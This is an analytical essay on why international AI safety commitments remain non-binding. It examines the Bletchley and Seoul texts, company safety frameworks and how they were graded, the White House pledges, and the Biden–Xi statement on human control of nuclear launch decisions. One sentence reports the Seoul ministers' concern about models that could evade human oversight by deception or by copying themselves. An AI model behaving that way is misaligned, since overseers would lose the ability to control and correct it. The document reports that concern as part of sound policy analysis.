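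The resolutions are about future conduct, so in principle a government could break them. The signatories resolve to work together through existing forums, intensify their cooperation, support a network of scientific research and keep up a global dialogue. But the resolutions set no amounts or deadlines, and a government that sent one official to one meeting could claim to have complied. On frontier risks, the signatories resolve "to identify, understand and as appropriate act", where "as appropriate" qualifies only "act". "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in a short document.

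The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to demanding evidence where it encourages AI developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities. The developers did not sign it, though, and encouragement creates no duty. The only date is in the last sentence, where the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did.

### Planning and noting at Seoul

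The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main government texts, which the Australian government reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the longer Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, signed neither.

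The leaders support the creation of AI safety institutes, call for more cooperation and "note" promises that companies had just made. In an annex on safety science, they list steps that their cooperation "may include", one of which is monitoring the harm that AI systems do. Nothing in the annex concerns governments monitoring each other's conduct.

The ministers describe the dangers in much more detail, including models that could help terrorists and other non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deception or copying themselves. They use the word "committed" four times, twice about access to AI resources, once about AI education and once about supporting advances in AI. They never use it in the section on safety, where their verbs are "recognise", "acknowledge", "note", "stress" and "plan".

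One of those plans is to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody mitigated them. The ministers have "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* presented this as a promise to agree on thresholds, and the UK government's page for the *Seoul Ministerial Statement* (2024) described "concrete steps", but the statement's wording is much weaker. If no proposals had appeared by the French summit, no government would have broken its word, and a government that helped to identify a threshold would still be free to let companies cross it.

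The table takes the clauses that come closest to an obligation.

| Clause | Who does what | By when | What would show a breach | Limit on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: cooperation | Governments intensify work on frontier risks | No date | Hardly anything short of ending all cooperation | No |
| Bletchley: national policy | Each government builds its own risk-based policies | No date | Having no policy at all | No |
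| Bletchley: transparency | Governments encourage developers to disclose their plans | No date | Nothing, since developers owe no disclosure | No |
| Seoul leaders: safety institutes | Governments support existing and new institutes | No date | Withdrawing support | No |
| Seoul ministers: thresholds | Governments plan to help identify severe risks | Before the French summit | Making no attempt | No |
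| Seoul ministers: weapons treaties | Governments affirm the importance of acting consistently with existing law | Already in force | Breaking the older treaties | Only limits that already existed |

The last row refers to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, among other instruments. Many of the governments already had duties under these instruments, so the Seoul statement added no new ones.

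None of these texts uses the word "shall", the usual verb of treaty obligation, provides for ratification, or gives any body the right to demand evidence. The first premise of the verification explanation, that the commitments are declaratory, is therefore true of all of them. But they are also shallow, which creates a difficulty for the rest of the explanation, because governments have put shallow promises into arms control treaties without arranging to check them.

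China did not join the Seoul Declaration, which was agreed by the United States, its allies and Singapore. If governments had left limits out of the Bletchley text because they couldn't check China's compliance, one might expect the Seoul text to be firmer, but it isn't. A defender of this explanation can fairly say that these countries had no reason to accept deep limits while China remained free to build. But that doesn't explain why they accepted no small obligations towards each other, such as a duty to report on their own safety testing.

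### What the organisers said they wanted

According to the explanation's second premise, the parties wanted limits that would bind them. The final texts cannot settle what anyone wanted, but the hosts did describe their aims. A week after Bletchley the British government reported to Parliament on five objectives, which the UK Parliament's record *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists:

1. A shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action.
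2. A process for continuing international collaboration.
3. Measures that individual organisations should take.
4. Areas for joint research, including how to evaluate what models can do.
5. A demonstration of how safe AI could do good around the world.

None of them restricts governments. The statement describes the declaration as an "initial, mutual understanding" and reports that participants disagreed about which risks to put first but agreed that evidence must underpin future decisions on AI safety. The need for evidence is a reason to postpone rules, but only because the technology is poorly understood, not because rivals might cheat.

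Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had given much the same reason in a speech on 26 October 2023, a few days before the summit. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also defended inviting China, saying that no serious strategy for AI could leave out a leading AI power. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, was more guarded. He welcomed China's attendance but thought it might not be appropriate for China to join sessions in which "like-minded countries" were working together, according to Meyer (2023) in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*. So the hosts did not fully trust China, but they seem to have wanted it there for an opening conversation, which is weak evidence that distrust spoiled a plan for limits.

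Meyer, a journalist at Fortune, was not surprised by the lack of firm commitments, since this was a first declaration and a compromise between rivals with conflicting aims and legal systems. He did not mention verification. He also cited a Financial Times report that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the declaration contained. This shows that some attendees wanted more, but it gives the second premise little support, because the academics could not commit Beijing and, as Meyer noted, their view was not China's official position.

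The plans for Seoul were no more ambitious. The UK government's announcement *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* promised "discussions on AI safety" and talks on spreading the technology's benefits. In November 2023, on the day the Bletchley text appeared, the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* that he would like the Korean summit to reach a consensus on "international standards and monitoring". The governments at Seoul did not take up the idea of monitoring.

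### Limits that never reached a draft

A defender of the verification explanation can answer that officials who believe a limit can't be checked leave it off the agenda months before a summit instead of negotiating it there. On this account, the hosts then describe the modest agenda that remains as what they wanted all along. That would fit Coe and Vaynman's theory, and often no text would record the deal that the rivals gave up.

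The reply is plausible, and a closer reading of the declarations can't refute it. The best evidence for it would be an early draft containing a cap on training runs, or a duty to notify other governments of large ones, with a note saying officials removed the provision because nobody could check compliance. Instructions to delegations would also help, as would a 2023 intelligence assessment of whether one country could detect another's training runs. Later testimony from negotiators would be weaker evidence, since by then they might have found the explanation convenient. The British statement to Parliament contains nothing of this kind.

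The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement both hint at a related problem by stressing how little anyone could yet measure. Ó hÉigeartaigh called it "exceptionally challenging" to establish safety guarantees for systems that can take many kinds of action in open-ended settings. If no test can show whether a model is dangerous, nobody can verify a ban on dangerous models, even with full access to every model. This is a real form of unverifiability, but it comes from immature science and would exist even between the closest allies. It is also narrow, since a limit on the computing power used in training would not depend on knowing whether the resulting model was dangerous.

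The lack of easily checked duties is harder for a defender of the unverifiability explanation to account for. Each government could have promised to publish its rules for frontier developers by a certain date, and anyone could have checked online whether it did. If fear of undetected cheating had been the main obstacle, governments should have been more willing to make promises of this kind. They made almost none, though the companies at Seoul did make one.

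### The companies' promise

On the first day of the Seoul summit the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China. The commitments are explicitly voluntary. Their wording is nevertheless firmer than that of any government text from the two summits. Each company promised to:

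1. assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deploying them;
2. set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
3. explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
4. set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all if nothing could bring the risk back down.

The companies also undertook to publish a safety framework covering these points by the French summit, which gave them until 10 February 2025.

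The promise not to develop or deploy is a real limit, but each company sets its own thresholds. The companies may also change their approach later, as long as they say so publicly and give reasons.

The drafters had clearly thought about checking compliance, since they wrote that it should be possible to assess whether a company had breached its thresholds. They also addressed the transparency–security trade-off by letting a company withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company should still share more with trusted bodies such as its home government, "as appropriate". Finally, each company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether it keeps to its framework, so a company could satisfy that clause by explaining that they take no part.

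The duty to publish by a date is different because everyone could see whether a company had met it, at no risk to anyone's secrets. Unverifiability therefore can't explain why it stayed voluntary. Some legislators have since gone further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that new laws increasingly build the frameworks into companies' reporting requirements.

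### Who published, and how graders marked them

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Before the chipmaker Nvidia published a framework, the list included ten of the 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing that METR counted.

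The Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter conduct by technology companies, graded all 16 companies just after the deadline. According to its press release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), Anthropic received the highest mark, a B-, and six received an F. The project found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component of their promises, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. It also found the risk thresholds vague in every framework, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

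Four more companies had joined the commitments by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies were slow to publish their policies after the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, counted 12 companies with published policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not honoured the commitment to publish. The commitments themselves imposed no penalty on a company that missed the deadline by months, even though rivals and journalists could see that it had.

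Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, then examined what the 12 published frameworks required. They took risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, turned them into 65 weighted criteria and scored each framework against them. The best score, Anthropic's, was 34%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that the promises are too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. In such cases, outsiders can't verify compliance even with access to all of a company's files, because the company never specified what compliance would be. More precise wording would have fixed this problem without any inspections.

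### Scoring the 2023 White House pledges

An earlier set of company promises has been examined more systematically. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run.

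Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a passage from the original wording. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the others in discussion with their co-authors. The pledges' vague wording was a main source of disagreement.

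OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Different versions of the study give the average as 52%, 53% or 54%, and the individual company scores average 52.5%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the abstract gives an average of 17% and the results section gives 22.9%. Only the 17% figure is consistent with the individual scores, since eleven companies scored zero and the best three scored two points out of three.

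These scores measure what companies disclose, and only indirectly what they do. Wang and colleagues note that, apart from one pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. A company that protects its model weights well might reasonably keep the details private for security. But the study found that at least one company publicly met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves. Some high scores also mean little. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically.

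The study also offers evidence on the depth of the pledges. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that followed averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the pledges. If so, some of the companies with the best scores had promised to do what they already did. Public documents rarely show what a company would have done without a pledge, so the researchers recommend that future signatories report what they changed.

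The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their pledges, which Wang and colleagues regard as a design flaw. Supporters of the pledges valued them for being faster and more flexible than legislation, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. One of the remedies Wang and colleagues suggest, requesting a short progress report after six months, would have sacrificed little of that speed or flexibility.

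### A published document and a safe model

The trackers and the academic scores are easy to mistake for evidence about whether AI models are safe. They answer the easier of these questions:

- **Has the company published a framework?** Anyone can find out online.
- **Does the framework contain what the company promised?** A careful reader can judge, although readers will differ over vague passages.
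- **Does the company follow it?** Somebody needs access to internal records, test results and staff.
- **If the company follows it, is the model safe?** Possibly nobody knows, including the company.

Most public grading assesses whether companies have published safety frameworks and what those frameworks contain. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and argues for letting independent reviewers check. At the time, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews. A favourable review would show that a company had followed its own rules, but not that the rules were good enough.

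Governments have also tried to test models directly. The British statement to Parliament reported that companies at Bletchley had agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. A government that can't access a model before its release has to take the developer's word about what the model can do.

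A treaty between states would be much harder to verify if it required models to be safe than if it required companies to publish their thresholds. In 2024, it was possible to check whether a company had published its thresholds, but not whether a model was safe. Only promises that a model is safe give much support to the view that unverifiability explains why AI commitments are declaratory.

### The pause pledges in 2026

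By 2026 the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks nobody could contain had come under strain. In February of that year Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

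The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, some citing what competitors might do. Its reviewers graded nine companies' safety frameworks from B-, for Anthropic, down to F for two companies. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns, and quoted Mistral's objection that the method penalises companies that release models openly. These are reasons to treat the letter grades with caution, but they cast less doubt on the finding about the pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new policies.

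It is arguable whether Anthropic's change broke its Seoul commitment. Anthropic committed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the model's risks below the company's thresholds, and an exception for close competition seems hard to reconcile with that. But the same document allows companies to revise their approach if they explain themselves publicly, which makes the commitment difficult to break, however good the monitoring.

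A lack of monitoring doesn't explain the pledge's failure either, since Anthropic announced the change and the press reported it within the month. The competitor condition suggests that the pledge was weak because a company pausing alone bears the whole burden while its rivals carry on. Companies might accept a shared limit if they could be sure that others were keeping it, in which case verification would matter a great deal. It is equally possible that they would not give up a lead on any terms. An offer of a mutual pause with inspections would help show which is true, but the Seoul commitments contained none.

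## The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions

The Lima statement of November 2024 involved only two governments, both nuclear-armed and deeply suspicious of each other. It concerned only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and the systems behind that decision are among the hardest for an outsider to inspect. If unverifiability has shaped any of the AI declarations, its influence should be visible in this one.

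### Two readouts and no signed text

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They signed nothing, but each government published its own summary of the meeting, or readout. According to the White House (2024), the presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same wording, except that it has "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

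The two readouts differ more in the sentences around the nuclear phrase. According to the American readout, the presidents also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI and improve its safety, and stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout omits both points but keeps the need for international cooperation and for "AI for good for all". The nuclear phrase is therefore the only statement about AI and weapons that appears in both.

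Neither government used the word "AI" in the sentence on human control of nuclear launch decisions, so strictly speaking the sentence isn't about AI, and readers have to infer the subject from the rest of the paragraph. The link is closer in Han and Yang's Chinese-language report for the state news agency Xinhua, where the phrase is the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance. A short English item from Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), makes the link explicit by adding "instead of AI". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, connected the American wording with Russian nuclear threats.

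Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the American readout would present the sentence as an agreement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Even if it was an agreement, the presidents did not define "human control" or "decision", set a date for a review or create a body to follow up. International law occasionally treats a public statement as binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing an end to its nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But the court looked for an intention to be bound, and neither readout shows one. Biden also had only two months left in office. When a reporter asked whether Donald Trump's incoming administration would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

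### How the phrase reached Lima

France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made similar pledges of their own. In June 2022 the United Kingdom promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI (Arms Control Association, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*). That summer the three countries promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Biden administration repeated much the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review in October.

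The three governments described their pledge as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were publicising an existing practice. They listed human control under risk reduction, separately from arms control, where they said they sought "reciprocal and verifiable" treaties along with less formal measures. The pledge appears a few lines below a promise not to aim nuclear weapons at any other state. Nothing in the paper suggests that they had wanted a verifiable treaty on human control and given it up.

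Washington next tried to persuade other countries to adopt the wording. The State Department included it in the political declaration on military AI that it released at The Hague in February 2023, and the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes the clause. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, counts twelve practices in that version and reports that no endorsing states had been announced by October. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements of a revised text. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) prints the revised text in full, with ten practices and no nuclear clause.

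Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, confirms in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the final declaration doesn't mention nuclear weapons. He doesn't explain the omission, and neither do Shawn Steene, who helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon, and his co-author Jenks. The nuclear clause may have put off potential endorsers. Unverifiability is a poor explanation, because the drafters kept other clauses that outsiders would also struggle to check, such as one on minimising unintended bias in military AI. The drafters also didn't intend outsiders to do the checking. The declaration asks that military AI be auditable, and Steene and Jenks explain that this means auditable by a state's own defence personnel.

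Between the two versions, Sullivan suggested a wider accord. In a June 2023 speech to the Arms Control Association, he said the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include China and Russia, could commit to keeping humans in the loop for the command and use of nuclear weapons. That November, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to work on AI risk. Their officials held the Geneva talks the following May. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the talks produced no significant results, although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

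In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul issued a "Blueprint for Action" that contained the broad wording of 2022. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. Two months later, Xi accepted the Lima sentence. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that this was the first time China had made such a statement. When reporters asked whether Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

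China may have changed its position less than that suggests, because the wording had also changed. Governments at Seoul promised human involvement in the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision, while the two presidents at Lima mentioned only the decision itself. Sullivan told reporters to ask the Chinese government for its reasons, and the Chinese foreign ministry did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to Dawn.

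### Sullivan's account of the delay

Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and he names two obstacles. Chinese officials are "inherently sceptical" of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would have exposed a difference with Moscow by talking to Washington about AI and nuclear weapons.

He does not mention verification as an obstacle, and he can't have forgotten it, because later in the same essay he raises it as a problem for AI agreements in general. Still, this is one participant's recollection in a short opinion article, and he has an interest in presenting a one-sentence result as hard won. Other accounts are less detailed. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) mentions "months of reported resistance" before the deal. The Chinese readout calls the dialogue on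 AI candid and constructive and does not discuss the bargaining. None of these accounts describes either government asking how it would check the other's compliance.

Sullivan's remarks on the day are better evidence of what Washington wanted, since he made them before anyone was arguing about why the deal was so modest. He described the Lima statement as nuclear risk reduction, by which he meant practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which he said concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control was a straightforward principle to start with. He gave no hint that a verified limit had been on offer, though a government that had sought one and failed to get it might also talk this way.

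A government can distrust a proposal without expecting the other side to break it. It may suspect that the talks are a way of learning about its arsenal, or object to holding them while relations are bad. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, an objection that better inspection methods would not have removed. So although rivals want verification because they distrust each other, a defender of the verification explanation cannot assume that Chinese scepticism is only a fear that Washington would cheat.

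### What checking the pledge would take

Suppose that Washington nevertheless wanted proof that no Chinese nuclear weapon could be launched without a human decision. Its inspectors would have to:

1. obtain a complete list of the systems that can order, transmit or carry out a launch, since a single undeclared route would defeat the inspection;
2. study the software and the standing orders closely enough to confirm that every route passes through a person;
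3. establish that the software they had studied was the software running in the command posts, submarines and missiles;
4. repeat the exercise whenever the software changed.

The list would be long. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, and that many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could.

Building or moving missiles takes time and leaves traces, but a technician could replace a program minutes after inspectors left. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it on a later visit. But the inspected country's own computer would report the fingerprint, so inspectors would have to trust the hardware as well. Even with perfect knowledge of the software, they could not tell whether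 the officer at the console would think about a recommendation or simply approve it.

By then the inspectors would have learned which sensors a country relies on, how long it takes to reach its leader, and which communication links carry the launch order. An attacker who wanted to prevent retaliation would need this information, so the trade-off between transparency and security is about as severe here as it can be.

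Without inspections, governments can still get some weaker evidence from published doctrine and, in the United States, from commanders' public testimony. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling a Senate committee in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". China provides less such evidence, so Beijing can judge American policy more easily than Washington can judge Chinese policy. In both cases, the evidence shows what a government intends but not what its machines can do.

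### Three cases

Even a government with full access would need to know what counted as a violation. Under the definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human is *in the loop* if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A human *on the loop* can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve its actions, and a fully automated weapon has no human in the loop. The department wrote this definition for weapons that engage particular targets, and the Lima readouts don't refer to it. Three cases show how much the presidents left undefined.

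If an officer took only minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation to launch, a person would still have made the decision, so on a literal reading both governments would be keeping their word. But the approval could be a formality if the officer saw only the system's conclusion and had four minutes to respond. People tend to trust machines too much (automation bias), and Shanahan expects the stress and time pressure of a crisis to make this worse. The presidents didn't say how much time or information a person needs to be in control, or which person must decide. American policy reserves the decision for the president, but a country that delegated it to a colonel would still comply with the Lima statement.

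If AI filters the early-warning information that a president sees, the president still decides, so the Lima sentence doesn't apply, even though the software may have determined what there was to decide about. In 1983 Soviet computers reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An automated filter could take over that judgement without taking any authority from the leader. Shanahan's main concern is this kind of influence, and he warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of events. The 2022 working paper does cover this case, because it includes actions critical to "informing" a decision. But it requires human involvement and doesn't prohibit AI, so having an analyst review the software's output might be enough.

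**A leader activates an automatic retaliation system in advance.** The Soviet Union built a similar system, called Perimeter. In the usual description, Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and if it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a crew in a bunker. Suppose a country built such a system without the crew. Its government could cite the Lima sentence and claim that the leader had made a human decision, though a conditional one, by turning the system on. A critic could cite the same sentence and answer that a machine would now be judging whether the condition had been met, perhaps after everyone able to overrule it was dead.

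Wording that covers the execution of a decision deals with automatic retaliation better. The US Congress used such wording in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, which made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution" of the president's nuclear decisions. The formulas compare as follows:

| Case | Lima statement (2024) | Three-power working paper (2022) | US Congress (fiscal year 2025) |
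|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves AI advice within minutes | Permitted | Probably permitted | Permitted |
| AI filters the warning picture | Not addressed | Permitted if humans stay involved | Not addressed |
| Automatic retaliation activated in advance | Unclear | Ruled out | Probably ruled out |

The entry for Congress in the last row is only "probably" because one could argue, at a stretch, that switching the system on is a positive human action. The Lima wording plainly excludes only a machine that starts a nuclear war without any person having authorised it. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this scenario "relatively easy to disavow".

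### Attempts to define human control

Governments have not closed these gaps since Lima. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. Their national statements have multiplied without converging:

- **The United States**, under Trump, said in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions.
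- **China**, in a white paper of November 2025, said that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control.
- **Russia** said in 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. In December 2024 it had objected to using "meaningful human control" and similar terms in international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them.
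- **India** told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control.

The Chinese text is hard to compare with the American one. A leader can bear ultimate responsibility for a decision that software largely made, just as a minister is responsible for a department's mistakes. But the requirement that weapons be under human control could cover carrying out a launch decision, while the Lima sentence leaves unclear whether it covers that step.

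Outside government, Shanahan proposes that American national security leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Shanahan also proposes that officials trace how AI in ordinary intelligence and weapons systems might influence a nuclear decision. These rules would directly address the problem of filtered warning information, and each country could adopt them without showing its systems to anyone.

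Perry World House has begun a project to find measures that Beijing, Washington and other nuclear powers might accept. It argues that an agreement could more easily refer to the commercial AI industry's testing standards, which are partly public, than to classified programmes. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author discuss steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses.

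A shared definition would require no inspections, and two governments that feared cheating could still agree on what would count as cheating, so unverifiability can't be what has stopped them. It may have made the work seem pointless, since a precise promise that nobody can check isn't much more reassuring than a vague one. Officials who want to avoid limiting how they use AI while they find out what it is good for also have a reason to leave the terms vague.

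### An uncheckable promise or an easy one

The Lima pledge fits the verification explanation well because nobody can realistically check it. But that explanation is right only if the two governments wanted something firmer, such as a treaty keeping AI out of launch systems, and gave it up because neither would open its command system to the other. They may instead have made the promise readily because neither meant to delegate the launch decision to a machine.

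The evidence is stronger for the alternative, that the promise required little sacrifice. In Lima, Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the promise, since delegating the launch decision would mean giving up the most important power of their office. In May 2026, the Trump administration went further than the Lima wording in a national report that did not depend on any Chinese concession, which a government would seldom do if it regarded the promise as a sacrifice.

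The change of wording between Seoul and Lima also suggests that China was avoiding limits on how its forces use AI. The Seoul wording covered human involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions, while the Lima wording covered only the decision itself. Neither government could check the other's compliance with either wording, so if unverifiability alone explained China's choices, China should have treated the two alike. Instead it declined the Seoul wording, which would have restricted its use of AI for warning and planning, and accepted the Lima wording, which hardly restricts it. The comparison is imperfect because the Seoul document was a multilateral text covering all military AI, and China may have disliked something else in it.

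Unverifiability could also have limited what the statement promised. A government that expects to keep its own promises but can't tell whether its rival will has reason to promise as little as possible. Uncertainty about American compliance might therefore have led Beijing to insist on the narrower wording. This would explain why the Lima statement is shallow, but not why it has no legal force.

The year of bargaining suggests that the pledge was not easy to agree on. If neither side wanted to delegate launch decisions to AI, they should have been able to agree on one sentence quickly. Sullivan makes the same point when he says that with the Chinese government there is "no such thing as low-hanging fruit".

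But a government can find it hard to make a promise that would be easy to keep. Both obstacles that Sullivan names concern agreeing with Washington in public, not changing what China does with its weapons. By agreeing, Beijing accepted an American agenda and separated itself from Moscow, and it would have done both even if the promise changed nothing about how it controls its weapons. The summit schedule probably lengthened the process too. Biden and Xi met in person at Woodside in November 2023 and not again until November 2024, so a text that wasn't ready for the first meeting had to wait a year before they could announce it together at the next.

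China may still have hesitated over the substance because it wanted to keep open a larger role for AI in its nuclear forces. The pledge would then have demanded more of China than it appears to, and China's eventual agreement would be harder to explain. The drafts that the two governments exchanged between Woodside and Lima would help to settle this. They would show whether Chinese negotiators had struck out the words "informing and executing", and whether either side had noted a question about how to verify compliance.

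## Whether limits on AI were seen as unverifiable

Without the negotiators' drafts, we have to infer what officials believed before they signed from what they and their advisers said. The date of each statement matters because an official who says in 2026 that AI is hard to verify may be describing what he thought in 2023, or he may have since found a respectable reason for a result he couldn't improve.

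### Officials' statements, then and later

Sullivan has come close to stating the belief, though he did so after leaving office in January 2025. In his essay recalling the Lima negotiations, he lists five ways in which arms control for AI differs from nuclear arms control, starting with verification. Missiles and warheads have "detectable signatures", he writes, while "counting algorithms" and working out everything an algorithm can do are much harder. He made the same comparison in February 2026 in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), adding that inspections and overflights had made nuclear agreements much easier to check.

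He described a difficulty but didn't conclude that agreements were out of reach. In the interview, he said he expected talks with China as serious and technical as those of the Cold War. He called capabilities and uses hard to count, but he did not say the same about computer chips. His administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and he told PBS that computing power was the most important ingredient of progress in AI. He could therefore have thought it nearly impossible to check a cap on what models can do, but much easier to check a cap on computing power.

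Officials who spoke while the texts were being negotiated gave reasons other than unverifiability for the modest results. Sunak said before Bletchley that nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write sensible laws for it, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries had to start somewhere. Both may still have privately believed that limits could not be verified, since politicians seldom explain in public why they didn't ask for something.

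The question was most likely to come up at the Geneva talks of May 2024, where American and Chinese delegations met to discuss the dangers of AI itself. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", and that they found talk of extreme risks "a bit abstract".

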